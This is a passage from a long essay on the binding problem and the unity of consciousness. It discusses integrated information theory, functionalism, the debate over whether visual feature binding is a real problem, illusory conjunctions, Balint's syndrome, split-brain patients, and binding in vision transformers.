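On IIT, unity depends on the physical system's causal structure, so two systems can run the same computation and differ in unity. If the pair of units that copy each other starts at (1,0), its values become (0,1), then (1,0), then (0,1). A larger network can go through the same values using four pairs of units, where each unit after the first pair copies a value from the pair before it. Whatever the starting values, the two networks agree after three steps. But signals in the larger network never return to an earlier unit, so its φ is zero.

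Adrien Doerig and colleagues based an objection to IIT on this type of conversion and called it the unfolding argument. For any limited period, one can replace a network that has loops with a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The two would give the same reports in any experiment, so no experiment that relies on reports could confirm that one is conscious and the other is not.

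A functionalist can answthat the two networks don't run the same computation in the sense that matters, because their internal organisation differs. Hoel likewise stresses that computational functionalism concerns a system's internal workings, whereas behaviourism considers only its outward behaviour. This reply doesn't work against a computer simulation, because a conventional computer could reproduce every step of a looped network in the right order, with a stored value for each unit. But IIT applies to the computer's physical circuits, not the program. Hoel notes that on IIT, artificial neural networks run as computer programs would not be integrated and so would not be conscious.

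If this is correct, the working test for representational unity provides little evidence for or against phenomenal unity. A looped physical network and a computer simulating it could each have P∧Q available as directly as P and Q, but perhaps only the physical network would have an experience that included both. Conversely, two units that copy each other have some integration according to IIT, although they can't report or reason about anything.

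Percy and Gómez-Emilsson also raise a difficulty for IIT about change over time. Suppose one complex in Mary's brain has the highest φ, and a moment later a separate complex elsewhere in her brain overtakes it. Perhaps Mary's self stays where it was and a new self appears in the other place, in which case her consciousness would not always be the largest in her brain. Or perhaps her self jumps to the new complex without passing through the space between. IIT theorists could avoid the choice by denying that a self lasts from one moment to the next. That is a serious position in philosophy, but it contradicts what we seem to find through introspection, and IIT relies on introspection for its axioms.

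It is also unclear how much the theory explains. Some of its defenders support the axiom of integration by arguing that when we try to conceive of an experience that is not unified, we really conceive of two experiences, each unified. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson are sympathetic, but point out that this shows at most that binding happens, not how. The explanation has to come from identifying experiences with complexes, and someone who asks why a high φ should feel like one experience will be told that this is what an experience is.

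### The functionalist reply

If IIT can stop at an identity, functionalists can too. They can say that being in one experience just is being processed in a specific way, and that nothing further has to bind the contents. Global workspace theory is a possible starting point. On this theory, a content is conscious when a central system of limited capacity broadcasts it to many other systems, such as those for speech, memory and planning. This fixes the level, because large brain systems broadcast in this way and molecules don't. It also gives a boundary, because processing that affects the workspace without entering it stays unconscious.

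Broadcasting alone would not guarantee unity, because a workspace could broadcast P and then Q. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson make the general point that a system can perform many functions one step at a time, whereas phenomenal binding requires contents to be present together. So the functionalist has to add a condition, and the obvious one is that phenomenal unity consists in representational unity among conscious contents. The men who counted letters would not satisfy this condition, since the total they passed along did not make the sentence available to anything.

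Opponents will reply that they can still imagine all this processing taking place with separate experiences of P and Q. A functionalist can answer that people who knew no chemistry could imagine water without H₂O, even though water is H₂O. The opponent's best response is that once we know how H₂O behaves, we can see why it is wet and fills lakes, but knowing how a workspace behaves does not let us see why its contents are experienced together. This is the dispute about zombies, applied to unity. A person's verdict on it will probably match their verdict on the hard problem, even though the two problems are different.

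Two recent lists of what a theory of consciousness should explain reflect the disagreement. Percy and colleagues treat how simple experiences combine into complex ones and where one experience ends and another begins as separate questions. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, treat binding as one aspect of a broader question about how conscious contents are organised. Their grouping makes sense if phenomenal unity consists in having the right content, but it leaves something out if two systems could have all the same contents while only one experienced them together.

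The philosopher David Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument gives functionalists some support on that last point. Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would keep saying the same things throughout, and Chalmers thinks it implausible that their experience could fade without their noticing. We can apply the same thought experiment to unity. If Mary's experiences of the song and the crossing gradually stopped being unified during the replacement, she would still sincerely say that she heard one while seeing the other.

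An IIT theorist can accept this case, because chips wired in the same way as the neurons could preserve the loops, and so the integration. Functionalists and IIT theorists disagree about what happens if a conventional computer takes over the work of all the chips and sends the same signals to Mary's body. The functionalist expects her experience to remain unified, provided the program preserves the right organisation, while the IIT theorist expects it to disappear, even though nothing Mary says would change.

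## The view that one of the binding problems is not real

If phenomenal binding is a further problem, neuroscience has at least two binding problems to solve. The functional problem is how the brain combines information, and the phenomenal problem is why a person experiences that information together. James Garson argued in 2001 that only the functional problem is real and that the phenomenal one rests on a confusion. By contrast, Scholte and de Haan (2025) argue in *Beyond binding* that the functional problem may not exist, at least in vision.

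### Garson's case against the phenomenal problem

Garson describes phenomenal binding as the fact that we experience a single world instead of a separate perceptual field for each sense. Functional binding is the problem of how a network like the brain links instances to types, such as registering that this particular thing is red. His general solution to this problem is that the brain arranges the information to be bound along different dimensions.

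The location maps for colour and shape described earlier are an example, since each has one dimension for the feature and another for place. Together they distinguish the two scenes in the four-unit example, even though no unit responds to both colour and shape. Separate maps therefore help with binding, although people often blame them for the binding problem.

Garson holds that the brain's separate maps already carry the information about what goes with what, so it is a mistake to think they break up something that the brain must put back together before we can experience it. If colour and shape need no special mechanism to combine them, neither do sight and hearing. The unity of perception therefore gives us no reason to look for one.

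In *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, Percy and Gómez-Emilsson reply that Garson may be right about how the brain relates the senses, but that he has described only functional binding. He defined phenomenal binding in terms of what we experience, but his solution is about how the brain organises information. They add that one of Garson's footnotes seems to acknowledge this limit. If so, he should have concluded only that binding across the senses works like binding within a sense.

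The reply seems right. If binding across the senses works like binding within vision, the phenomenal problem goes away only if vision doesn't raise it too. But we can also ask why someone experiences the left and right halves of one visual scene together. Garson does remove a bad reason for believing in the phenomenal problem, namely that the brain processes features in different places. Anyone who still believes in it should be able to explain why it would arise even if the brain kept everything in one map. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson can do this, since their example of the "pixels" of a single image doesn't depend on separate maps.

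If Garson were right, explaining the unity of consciousness would require no mechanisms beyond those that organise and use information. But the maps alone would not guarantee representational unity. Suppose the machine with two logs adds the time to every entry. The shared time now links the song to the crossing, much as a shared place links red to square. A speech module that reads one log at a time, with no memory of the other, still can't report the song and the crossing together. So someone who accepts Garson's conclusion still has to find out which contents a system can use jointly.

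### The case against a functional problem in vision

Neuroscientists have often described visual cortex as a set of specialised areas, such as one for colour and another for motion. Scholte and de Haan argue that this description is wrong, and that the binding problem may be a product of it rather than a problem the brain has to solve.

Part of the case for this view concerns patients who supposedly lost a single visual ability. After strokes on both sides of her brain, L.M. could still detect slower movements, but she had trouble with some shapes and with copying complex figures. Researchers nonetheless often present her as having lost only the ability to see motion. M.S., a well-known case of colour blindness caused by brain damage, also had difficulty recognising objects and faces.

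Scholte and de Haan also cite their own study of more than 300 stroke patients, which tested eight visual features, including colour, shape and motion. They report no consistent relationship between a deficit in one feature and damage to a particular region, including between motion deficits and damage to area MT, which textbooks treat as the motion area. They did find the well-established link between damage to early visual cortex and blind regions of the visual field, so their methods could detect at least some such relationships.

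They propose that visual cortex represents features that naturally occur together, instead of having specialised areas. For example, the colours of fruits and leaves go with particular textures. Neurons that respond to an apple's roundness, redness and smoothness fire together because those features have so often appeared together. The psychologist Vincent Di Lollo had made a similar argument in a 2012 paper, calling the feature-binding problem "ill-posed".

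Scholte and de Haan use deep neural networks, which learn to recognise objects by processing images through many layers, to argue that vision can work this way. They argue that these networks never separate an object's features, so they never have to rejoin them. The networks also don't need a unit for every possible combination of features, probably because natural images contain only some of the combinations. Scholte and de Haan admit that the networks depend so closely on their current input that they can't keep a stable representation of an object when something briefly hides it.

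Natural regularities can make binding easier. If every banana were yellow and every strawberry red, a system that registered yellow, red, a banana and a strawberry would have enough information to determine which fruit had which colour. In Huang and colleagues' terms, the feature code F would determine the object code O. If the usual pairing held 90% of the time and the reverse pairing 10%, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain. But Scholte and de Haan introduce the binding problem with a red car and a blue bicycle, and cars and bicycles come in both colours. If the two pairings are equally common, one bit of uncertainty remains, and the visual system has to use the image to resolve it.

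Research on practice also gives the proposal only partial support. At the Vision Sciences Society symposium, Tse and colleagues reported that people searching for a particular conjunction of features get faster with practice, until the target almost pops out of the display. We would expect this if the brain learned to code frequent combinations directly. But the improvement also carries over to combinations they have not practised, so they must be learning something more general than particular combinations.

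### Responding to two features without binding them

Much of the evidence that Scholte and de Haan cite shows that the same neurons or areas respond to several features, but responding to several features is not enough to solve the binding problem. Suppose a unit's response to an object is the sum of a number for colour (2 for red, 1 for blue) and a number for shape (3 for a square, 1 for a circle), and its responses to two objects add up. A red square and a blue circle give 5 + 2 = 7. A blue square and a red circle give 4 + 3 = 7, so the unit can't distinguish the two scenes even though it responds to both colour and shape.

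If the unit multiplies the two numbers instead, the first scene gives 6 + 1 = 7 and the second gives 3 + 2 = 5. The unit now carries information about the pairing, because its response to colour depends on the shape. Binding therefore depends on whether neurons code the two features interactively, as this unit does, or independently.

In *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, Taylor and Xu (2022) tested this by scanning the brains of twelve people as they watched red and green spirals that wound clockwise or counterclockwise. In some blocks, a red clockwise spiral alternated every second with a green counterclockwise one. In others, a red counterclockwise spiral alternated with a green clockwise one. The scanner's signal is too slow to follow the alternation, so each block gave roughly the sum of the responses to its two spirals. Both kinds of block contained the same four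 features, as the two scenes in the four-unit example do.

Taylor and Xu then trained a classifier to use brain activity to tell the two kinds of block apart. It was right 56.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing, when it used the 300 most active points across the early visual areas V1 to V4. It scored between 48.9% and 50.9% in the higher areas that respond most to shape or colour. A second experiment, with thirteen people and curvy or spiky patterns in place of spirals, found no reliable evidence of conjunction coding in any area.

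Nearly every area carried information about each feature separately, so Scholte and de Haan seem right that colour and form share most visual areas. But those areas appear to code the two features largely independently. The result is not final, because a scanner could miss scattered conjunction neurons. A later conference poster, Swinchoski, Taylor and Xu's *Conjunctive representation of colors and shapes* (2024), concerns conjunction coding in higher visual and parietal areas. Taylor and Xu suggest that the visual areas might bind colour to form through shared location, and that parietal cortex might then extract the pairings for conscious perception and for tasks. That would solve the functional problem in a way quite close to Garson's.

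Behavioural evidence also suggests that people can perceive two features of one object separately. In *Non-binding relationship between visual features*, Rangelov and Zeki (2014) briefly showed people single bars and tested how well they identified each bar's colour and orientation. If the brain represented the two features as a unit, people should have been more likely to get one right when they got the other right. But their accuracy on one feature was independent of their accuracy on the other, even though they were attending to the bar.

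### What artificial networks show about the brain

Artificial networks fit the proposal better. Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, studied five networks trained to recognise objects. They showed each network 50 objects in 12 colours and, for each object, measured how similar the network's responses to the different colours were. If a network codes colour independently of form, the pattern of similarities should be the same for a hat as for a necklace. In the first layer of every network, the patterns for different objects were almost identical, with an average correlation above 0.98. In later layers they diverged, which means the networks increasingly coded colour and form together.

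Untrained networks showed much less of this change, so learning to recognise objects produced most of it. This supports the claim that a network can come to code conjunctions without a separate binding step. However, Taylor and Xu also examined a network trained on images without their natural colours and textures, each redrawn by researchers in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This network coded colour and form together at least as strongly as one trained on ordinary photographs. On Scholte and de Haan's account, conjunctions are learned from natural pairings of colour and form, but this network can't have learned its conjunctions that way.

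These tests also used one object at a time, so a network could not mix up the features of different objects. Vision-language models, which process images and text, make binding errors when several objects are present. And if networks code conjunctions where the brain mostly codes features independently, their success is weak evidence about how the brain binds features.

Separating features may even be useful. Sereno and Han reported at the Vision Sciences Society symposium that networks with one pathway for identity and another for location were more accurate and needed less training than networks with a single pathway. The advantage grew with the number of objects, which also makes binding harder. If the same holds for the brain, evolution could have favoured some separation of features even though it creates a need for binding.

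### How much the 2026 reply concedes

Roelfsema and Serre (2026) defended the functional problem in *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision*, a letter responding to the original article. According to Scholte and de Haan, Roelfsema and Serre contend that perceiving coherent objects generally requires binding features across segregated maps. Scholte and de Haan (2026) reply in *Beyond binding: specialization without segregation* that the maps are specialised but not segregated. Some patches of area V4, for instance, respond most strongly to colour but also carry information about form and position. Damage to such a patch could cause a selective loss of colour vision because the patch contributed so much to it, even if the patch also coded other features.

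Scholte and de Haan also argue that many conjunctions of features are available from the first pass of signals through visual cortex. On this view, someone recognises a hand almost automatically because its curves, texture and colour go together predictably, but working out whose hand it is takes further processing. They accept that attention, grouping and feedback between areas become necessary when natural regularities leave a pairing ambiguous, or when a task requires explicit judgements about relations.

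This concession greatly weakens the original denial. The two scenes in the four-unit example are ambiguous in just this way, and so are the car and the bicycle. Both sides now agree that the brain sometimes has to solve a functional binding problem, and they disagree about how often. The problem is real even if it arises only in some scenes, and Scholte and de Haan may well be right that familiar objects seldom raise it.

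### Binding colour to the wrong motion

If the brain has to work out which features go together, it should sometimes combine them incorrectly. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, argues that it does, and that neither Scholte and de Haan nor Di Lollo tried to explain these errors. Scholte and de Haan do discuss the illusory conjunctions that people report after brief displays. They attribute them to arbitrary combinations of features that disrupt the usual regularities, but some of Arnold's examples last much longer than these illusions.

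One of them is an illusion that Wu, Kanai and Shimojo described in 2004. Red and green dots fill a wide screen. In the centre, the red dots move up and the green dots move down. Towards the edges, the red dots move down and the green dots move up. Someone who keeps looking at the centre can see all the red dots moving up, including those at the edges that are really moving down. The person sees the right colours and directions at the edges but pairs them wrongly.

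Crayen, Treue and Esghaei (2024), in *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual features*, measured the effect in 18 people. Each person looked at the centre of the screen and used a joystick to report continuously which way the dots of one colour were moving on the right-hand side. The true direction on that side was always clear, but the experimenters varied how colour and direction were paired in the centre. The central dots had the same pairing as the dots on the right in one condition and the opposite pairing in another. In a third, half the central dots of each colour moved up and half moved down, so colour and direction were not paired in the centre.

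| Pairing in the centre | Red and green dots | Yellow and blue dots | Red and green dots, with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on the right | 69% | 72% | 68% |
| No consistent pairing | 56% | 56% | 59% |
| Opposite to the right | 44% | 46% | 52% |

The percentages show how often people reported the true direction. For red and green dots, an opposite pairing in the centre lowered this figure by 12 points compared with a centre that gave no clue. The result for yellow and blue dots was similar, so the illusion doesn't depend on how the eye handles red and green. A narrow blank gap between the centre and the sides weakened the centre's influence, perhaps because it made the sides easier to see as separate objects.

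Even without a misleading centre, people did only slightly better than guessing (56%, middle row), so the visual system had little evidence about the pairing at the sides and may have filled it in from the centre. Scholte and de Haan could say that the visual system is relying on a natural regularity, since things of the same colour in one scene often move together. But using that regularity to settle which colour goes with which motion is a way of solving the binding problem. The illusion does not show that the brain has a separate mechanism for this, because feedback from the centre could also change the activity of neurons that code colour and motion jointly.

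Arnold gives a related example involving time. A pattern rotates one way and then the other, and changes between red and green halfway through each rotation. Each colour therefore accompanies each direction equally often, yet people report that the pattern mostly rotates clockwise while it is green. They seem to pair each colour with motion from slightly earlier. Researchers disagree about the cause, but they all have to explain how people come to pair a colour with a motion it did not accompany.

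Arnold also says that the stroke study's results contradict its authors' summary, because the study linked selective problems with motion to damage in two regions, the right temporo-parietal junction and the right lateral occipital cortex. That is a fair objection to the claim that deficits are not consistently linked to regions. It doesn't show that either region codes only motion, for the reason Scholte and de Haan gave about patches of V4.

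### Unity if vision had no binding problem

If Scholte and de Haan's original claim were right, and visual cortex coded the colour, shape and motion of each object together from the start, nothing would have to join these features before someone could see a car as one thing. Researchers interested in objectual unity, the unity of our awareness of objects, could then ask how joint codes support experience instead of looking for a binding mechanism. *Feature Binding and Object Perception* defends a conclusion of this kind, that explaining objectual unity does not require solving a feature-binding problem.

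They would still have to explain why Mary experiences the song together with the warmth of the wheel. Those two contents have no regular connection in nature, so her brain is unlikely to have learned a joint code for them. The cases that Bayne and Chalmers use to show that feature binding can't explain global unity would be just as difficult as before. James's problem would also be just as difficult, since separate groups of neurons might still code the car and the protesters.

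The denial would matter more for representational unity. Scholte and de Haan say that in a brain that uses overlapping codes, "binding" refers to how accessible conjunctions are, which is close to what the working test checks. But their evidence is largely that researchers can decode conjunctions from neural activity or from networks, which doesn't show that the system itself can use them. If later brain areas read these conjunctions directly, "there is a yellow banana" could be available to Mary as directly as "there is something yellow". "There is a red car" might become available only after she attends to the car. It would still pass the test, as long as attention produced the pairing itself and she didn't have to infer it from a colour and shape she had already accessed separately.

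## Whether binding and unity come apart in human cases

If binding features unifies experience, people who bind features badly should also have less unified experiences. Anyone who sees a crowded display too briefly will make some binding errors, and certain kinds of brain damage make such errors common. Split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres, allow the opposite test. Each hemisphere can still bind the features it processes, but what one processes may no longer be united with what the other processes.

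### A letter in the wrong colour

In Treisman and Schmidt's 1982 experiment, people saw each display of digits and coloured letters for about 200 milliseconds. They had to report the digits first, which kept them from attending to each letter in turn. Treisman says in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects* that people reported illusory conjunctions on about a third of trials, nearly as often as correct combinations.

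Some of these errors could be guesses. Someone who saw a T but missed its colour might guess "green" when another letter happened to be green. In *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, Prinzmetal (1981) describes a search task that Treisman and Schmidt used to distinguish guessing from misbinding. People reported two digits and then said whether a particular coloured letter, such as a red N, had appeared.

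| Example of a display | How often people said they saw the red N |
|---|---|
| Red N, green X, blue S | 68% |
| Green N, red X, blue S | 35% |
| Green N, brown X, blue S | 22% |

With the last display, people could make errors only by mistaking one feature for another, such as green for red. With the middle one, they could also attribute the X's red to the N. The difference of 13 percentage points is therefore a rough measure of misbinding.

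People might have answered "yes" because the middle display contained both red and an N, even though they never saw a red N. One of Prinzmetal's own experiments is hard to explain this way. Twelve people looked for a plus sign in two rows of circles, which they saw for about 80 milliseconds on average. On the critical trials there was no plus, but one circle contained a vertical line and another a horizontal line. People reported a plus on 22% of trials when the two lines were in the same row and on 15% when they were in different rows, although the lines were equally far apart. Someone who merely counted features would have erred equally often in both cases. Five of the twelve also remarked, unprompted, that they sometimes saw more than one plus or more than two lines, though the experimenter had told them this never happened.

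Researchers still disagree about the cause of these errors. Treisman and Schmidt found that illusory conjunctions disappeared when people did not have to report digits, and attributed this to attention. *Illusory conjunctions* objects that the two conditions also differed in how long people saw the display, how soon they reported it and how sure they were of where to look. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, argue that many errors between neighbouring letters come from crowding, in which nearby shapes interfere with each other. For letters further apart, they tested whether people saw the right combination but forgot it while reporting the digits. People made fewer errors when they reported the letter first, but still made some, so Henderson and McClelland conclude that forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

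Whatever causes the error, someone who sees a green T when the T was brown experiences the greenness and the shape as belonging to one thing, so the experience has objectual unity even though the pairing is wrong. The person can also report the digits and the letters together, and nothing in the results suggests that their experience was divided. Accurate binding is therefore not necessary for unity. But these people still bound features, even if wrongly. A better test of whether unity requires binding would be someone who experiences a colour without experiencing it as the colour of anything.

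### A colour floating off to one side

A patient known as R.M. may have had experiences like that. Two strokes had damaged both his parietal lobes, leaving him with Balint's syndrome, in which people typically see only one object at a time and can't tell where it is. According to UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*, Lynn Robertson, Treisman and Stacia Friedman-Hill showed him a red X and a yellow O, and he said he saw a yellow X. He made such errors even when he could look freely.

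*A world unglued* (Dalrymple, Barton and Kingstone, 2013) reports that R.M. could still identify letters and colours but couldn't say whether a word was at the top, middle or bottom of a rectangle. Treisman's theory predicts that trouble locating things and trouble binding features will occur together, because it holds that people bind features by attending to the place they share. Healthy people can also register a feature without its place. Treisman describes an experiment in which people looked for either an orange letter or an H among red Os and blue Xs. Even when they misplaced the target by more than one position, they identified it correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

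R.M.'s own descriptions are more informative about unity than his errors. He said of one display that "the color is floating off to one side". Taken literally, this means that he saw the colour but did not experience it as belonging to the letter, so objectual unity had failed. Yet he placed the colour to one side *of* something, which suggests that he experienced both in one space. Robertson's impression was that R.M. saw "total chaos", with colours and shapes appearing, disappearing and changing size, but a chaotic experience can still be unified at each moment.

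R.M. is difficult to use as evidence because people with Balint's syndrome may experience very little at any one time. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a patient who was watching a film when the character she was looking at suddenly reeled across the room. Another character had apparently thrown a punch, but the patient had never seen him. If she had no experience of the second character, there was nothing to unite with her experience of the first.

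Binding may also affect how much such patients experience. Another patient did not see several circles on a page until a line joined them, and then he reported two circles that looked like spectacles. He seems to have become aware of both once they formed a single object. *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception* (Treccani, 2018) argues that feature binding and spatial attention are critically involved in conscious vision. If so, a complete failure of binding might leave a person with little visual experience rather than a unified experience of unbound features.

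Balint's syndrome also seems to affect representational unity. *Seeing without a Scene* describes a patient who could see only one object at a time when a doctor in a white coat showed her a comb and a pipe. She once reported the white coat, paused for several seconds, and then said she thought there was something like a comb and a jacket, though she did not know why she thought so. Later, she called an opaque yellow water pitcher a "pitcher of lemonade". She had the shape and colour right but had apparently inferred that the pitcher was transparent and held a yellow liquid. By the working test, she could access each content but had to work out how they went together, so her case is not a clean example of binding failing while every kind of unity survives.

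### Parts without a whole

Integrative agnosia mainly impairs part-whole binding. Patients can see the parts of an object but struggle to combine them into something they recognise. One man with the disorder could copy drawings and identify objects by touch, and he still knew what the objects looked like. But he had great difficulty recognising them by sight, especially when he saw them briefly or figures overlapped.

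*Implicit integration in a case of integrative visual agnosia* describes another patient, S.E., whose stroke had affected visual pathways on both sides of the brain. One test used large letters made of small ones, such as an H made of small Ss. S.E. could not identify the large letters, but when he had to respond to the small ones, the large letter interfered as much as it does in healthy people. Pictures of objects also affected his later decisions about the words for those objects, while scrambled versions did not. His visual system had evidently put the parts together, although he could not use the result to say what he saw.

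Bayne cites visual agnosia as a case in which people fail to bind features into objects but still experience them together. S.E. fits that description fairly well. To see small Ss as an arrangement, he presumably had to see several of them in one visual field, much as the people in Revonsuo's study saw a jumble of dots before a shape emerged. But the researchers measured recognition and response times, which can't establish whether his experience was unified.

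S.E.'s part-whole binding had not failed completely, either. He could recognise each small S, which is itself a whole made of curves, so he could bind parts into wholes at one level but not at the level above. R.M. also kept some part-whole binding, since he saw a yellow X and so must have bound its two strokes. No patient described here had lost binding altogether, so we can't learn from these cases whether experience could be unified without any binding.

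### Binding that people cannot report

R.M. also bound more than he could report. In the Stroop test, people name the colour of a word's letters and are slower if the word names a different colour. With one word on the screen, this effect doesn't require binding, because registering red and the word GREEN separately is enough to cause a conflict. But Dalrymple and colleagues describe a version in which R.M. saw two words, one coloured and one white. He did badly when he had to identify the coloured word, yet his response times indicated that his visual system had matched the colour to the right word.

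At the Vision Sciences Society symposium in May 2026, Karakose-Akbiyik and Caramazza presented D.H., a patient with neglect, a disorder of attention to one side. D.H. could report the colour, orientation and location of shapes on the left half of objects but was unaware of the shapes themselves. This is almost the reverse of the problem R.M. had, which was knowing which shapes were present but not where their colours belonged.

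Quilty-Dunn argued at the same symposium that vision can also bind features without attributing them to an object. *Sensory Binding Without Sensory Individuals* suggests how this might work. A sentence such as "that object is red and square" has one word that stands for the object and others that stand for its features, but a colour photograph has no separate part that stands for the object. Each pixel has a hue, a brightness, a saturation and two position coordinates, so it amounts to a point in a five-dimensional space. The pixel binds these values because it has all of them at once. A photograph of a marble cylinder and a wooden cube therefore differs from one of a wooden cylinder and a marble cube, although no part of either photograph is a label for an object.

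Quilty-Dunn's main evidence that vision uses both methods is an experiment by Mordkoff and Halterman. People pressed a left or right key in response to a coloured shape in the middle of a screen and ignored the coloured shapes on either side. The combinations of colour and shape at the sides never appeared in the middle, so they had no assigned key, but each tended to appear when a particular key was correct. Suppose yellow diamonds and blue squares go with the left key, and blue diamonds and yellow squares with the right. Each colour and each shape then appears equally often with both keys, so only the combinations help to predict the answer.

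People did better when the shapes at the sides matched the correct key, so their visual systems must have registered combinations they were not attending to. But when people had to respond to particular combinations of colour and shape, so that the same combinations at the sides also had their own keys, unattended combinations had no effect. Quilty-Dunn concludes that attention is necessary for binding features in a form that people can use for decisions and reports, but not for binding as such.

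If that is right, illusory conjunctions are errors in only one type of binding. Someone who reports a green T may also have a picture-like representation in which the T is brown. For the unity of consciousness, this means correct binding somewhere in a person's visual system is not enough for them to experience the features as belonging to one object. But the experiment doesn't show that the unattended combinations were unconscious, because people may experience things they aren't attending to. Quilty-Dunn deliberately leaves conscious experience out of the argument.

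### TAX and ABLE

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that connects the two hemispheres. Because the left half of the visual field goes to the right hemisphere and the right half to the left, an experimenter can then show each hemisphere something different. In an example philosophers often use, the word TAXABLE flashes up with TAX to the left of the point the patient is looking at and ABLE to the right. The patient will typically say "able", because the left hemisphere usually controls speech. The left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, will write "tax", and the patient gives no sign of having seen the whole word.

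Each hemisphere has bound strokes into letters and letters into a string, but nothing has bound the two strings into one word. Part-whole binding has failed along with access to the whole, so TAXABLE is a poor example of unity failing while binding works. A better example would show a red square and a blue circle on the left, and a blue square and a red circle on the right. Each hemisphere would see two objects and have to bind the right color to each shape, but neither would have to bind anything across the middle. There is some reason to think both could do it. In 1989 Steven Luck and colleagues found that split-brain patients searched displays covering both sides faster than healthy people did, apparently because each hemisphere searched its own half. Each hemisphere therefore seems to direct its own attention, which is necessary for binding according to Treisman's theory.

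On the two-stream reading, associated with the neuroscientist Roger Sperry, one stream of consciousness contains TAX and another contains ABLE. This explains the two answers directly, but it less easily explains why patients behave normally outside the laboratory and don't feel divided. Its defenders reply that patients usually move their eyes, so both hemispheres see much the same things. Tye accepts two streams only while an experiment keeps the information separate.

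Bayne has proposed a single-stream reading in which consciousness switches between the hemispheres, so the patient experiences TAX or ABLE but not both at the same moment. This preserves the unity thesis, but it implies that one hemisphere can read a word or guide a hand without consciousness while consciousness is in the other. Bayne and Chalmers suggest another possible single-stream reading, in which the patient experiences both words together but cannot access them together, as may happen with the rows of letters in Sperling's experiment.

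On the partial-unity reading, the experiences of TAX and ABLE are each unified with some third experience but not with each other. The third might be a feeling of unease, since the operation leaves the connections between deeper parts of the brain intact. This reading fits the anatomy better than the others. Many philosophers object that they can't imagine what such a mind would be like. Michael Lockwood thought this objection was weak. That seems right, because anyone who tries to imagine both halves will do so in a single act of imagination, which unites them.

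In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. The patients could report whether something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and could identify and locate it well above chance, whether they answered with either hand or in words. But they could not compare a shape on the left with a shape on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

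These results closely match the difference between access unity and representational unity. The speech system could use a shape from either side, so the two contents met the Stanford Encyclopedia's condition for access unity. But the patients couldn't say whether the shapes were the same, which they should have been able to do if both shapes had been available together.

Other split-brain researchers, including Michael Gazzaniga, replied that information may have passed between the hemispheres outside the brain. Each hemisphere can partly control the hand on its own side, and one can pick up cues from movements the other produces. A small movement might be enough to convey that something appeared at the top left, but not the details of a shape. If so, the patients' answers don't show that one subject had access to both sides.

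The results also depend on how complete the operation was. In 2025 Tyler Santander and colleagues reported that about a centimetre of surviving fibres at the back of the corpus callosum kept one patient's hemispheres integrated. A patient who passes these tests may therefore have a connection that the surgeon missed, although Pinto and colleagues used scans to check for this.

### Why disunity might go unreported

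In 1978, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a patient whose case illustrates how little a person might notice. His left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. When he had to choose matching pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. Asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it explained the shovel with the information it had.

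A person needs access to two experiences to report that they are not unified. Suppose TAX and ABLE occur in separate streams and only ABLE reaches the speech system. The patient will sincerely report only ABLE, because the speech system has no information about TAX. Suppose instead that both reach the speech system, but there is still nothing it is like to experience them together. The patient will say "I saw TAX and ABLE", exactly as someone with a unified experience would, so neither case produces a report of disunity.

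Reports can also mislead in the opposite direction. A patient who fails to report the whole word might have experienced all of it and lacked only joint access to its parts. Pinto and colleagues tried to measure awareness by asking patients how confident they were, but a confidence rating is also a report, so it raises the same problem.

So the fact that R.M. and S.E. did not describe their experience as divided is only weak evidence that it was unified. If split-brain patients cannot detect disunity by introspection, then healthy people's failure to find any is also weak support for the unity thesis. Treisman observes that perception feels effortless, and suggests that people have no conscious access to the operations behind it. They may also be unable to tell whether its results are unified.

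### How far the cases form a double dissociation

In neuropsychology, a double dissociation occurs when some people lose ability A but keep B, while others lose B but keep A. This pattern is good evidence that the two abilities depend on partly different processes.

The evidence comes fairly close to showing that feature binding and representational unity can each fail without the other. Healthy people who see a brief display may report "a green T and a brown N" when the colours were the other way round, so they have the conjunction of two contents but have bound the wrong colour to each letter. Split-brain patients can identify a shape on either side but can't compare the two. The comparison is imperfect because the healthy people's errors follow a 200-millisecond flash, while the patients' deficits are lasting effects of surgery. The split-brain experiments also did not test feature binding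 with several objects on each side.

Human cases show only half a dissociation between part-whole binding and unity. S.E. could not identify a whole but gave no sign of disunity. In the TAXABLE example, part-whole binding and representational unity both fail because of the same missing connection.

The case that binding and unity can occur separately is weakest for phenomenal unity. R.M.'s floating colour suggests that phenomenal unity can survive when objectual unity fails, but only if a brief remark is taken literally. Showing that binding can occur without phenomenal unity would require a person who binds features normally but has two experiences that are not experienced together. Split-brain patients may be such people, but only on the two-stream and partial-unity readings, and experiments have not yet ruled out a single stream.

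## Which binding tasks artificial networks perform

With an artificial network, unlike a patient's visual system, researchers can read out everything that has been bound and undo one step of the processing to see what changes, so they can test each binding task separately.

### Segregation

A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of square patches and represents each patch by a long list of numbers, called its embedding. Each layer updates the embeddings through attention, an operation that passes information between patches. The design does not reserve a separate part of the representation for each object.

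Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether the embeddings still carry information about which patches belong together. They took networks already trained on large image collections and trained a small probe to judge, from pairs of embeddings from photographs, whether the two patches lay on the same object. Most pairs do not, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

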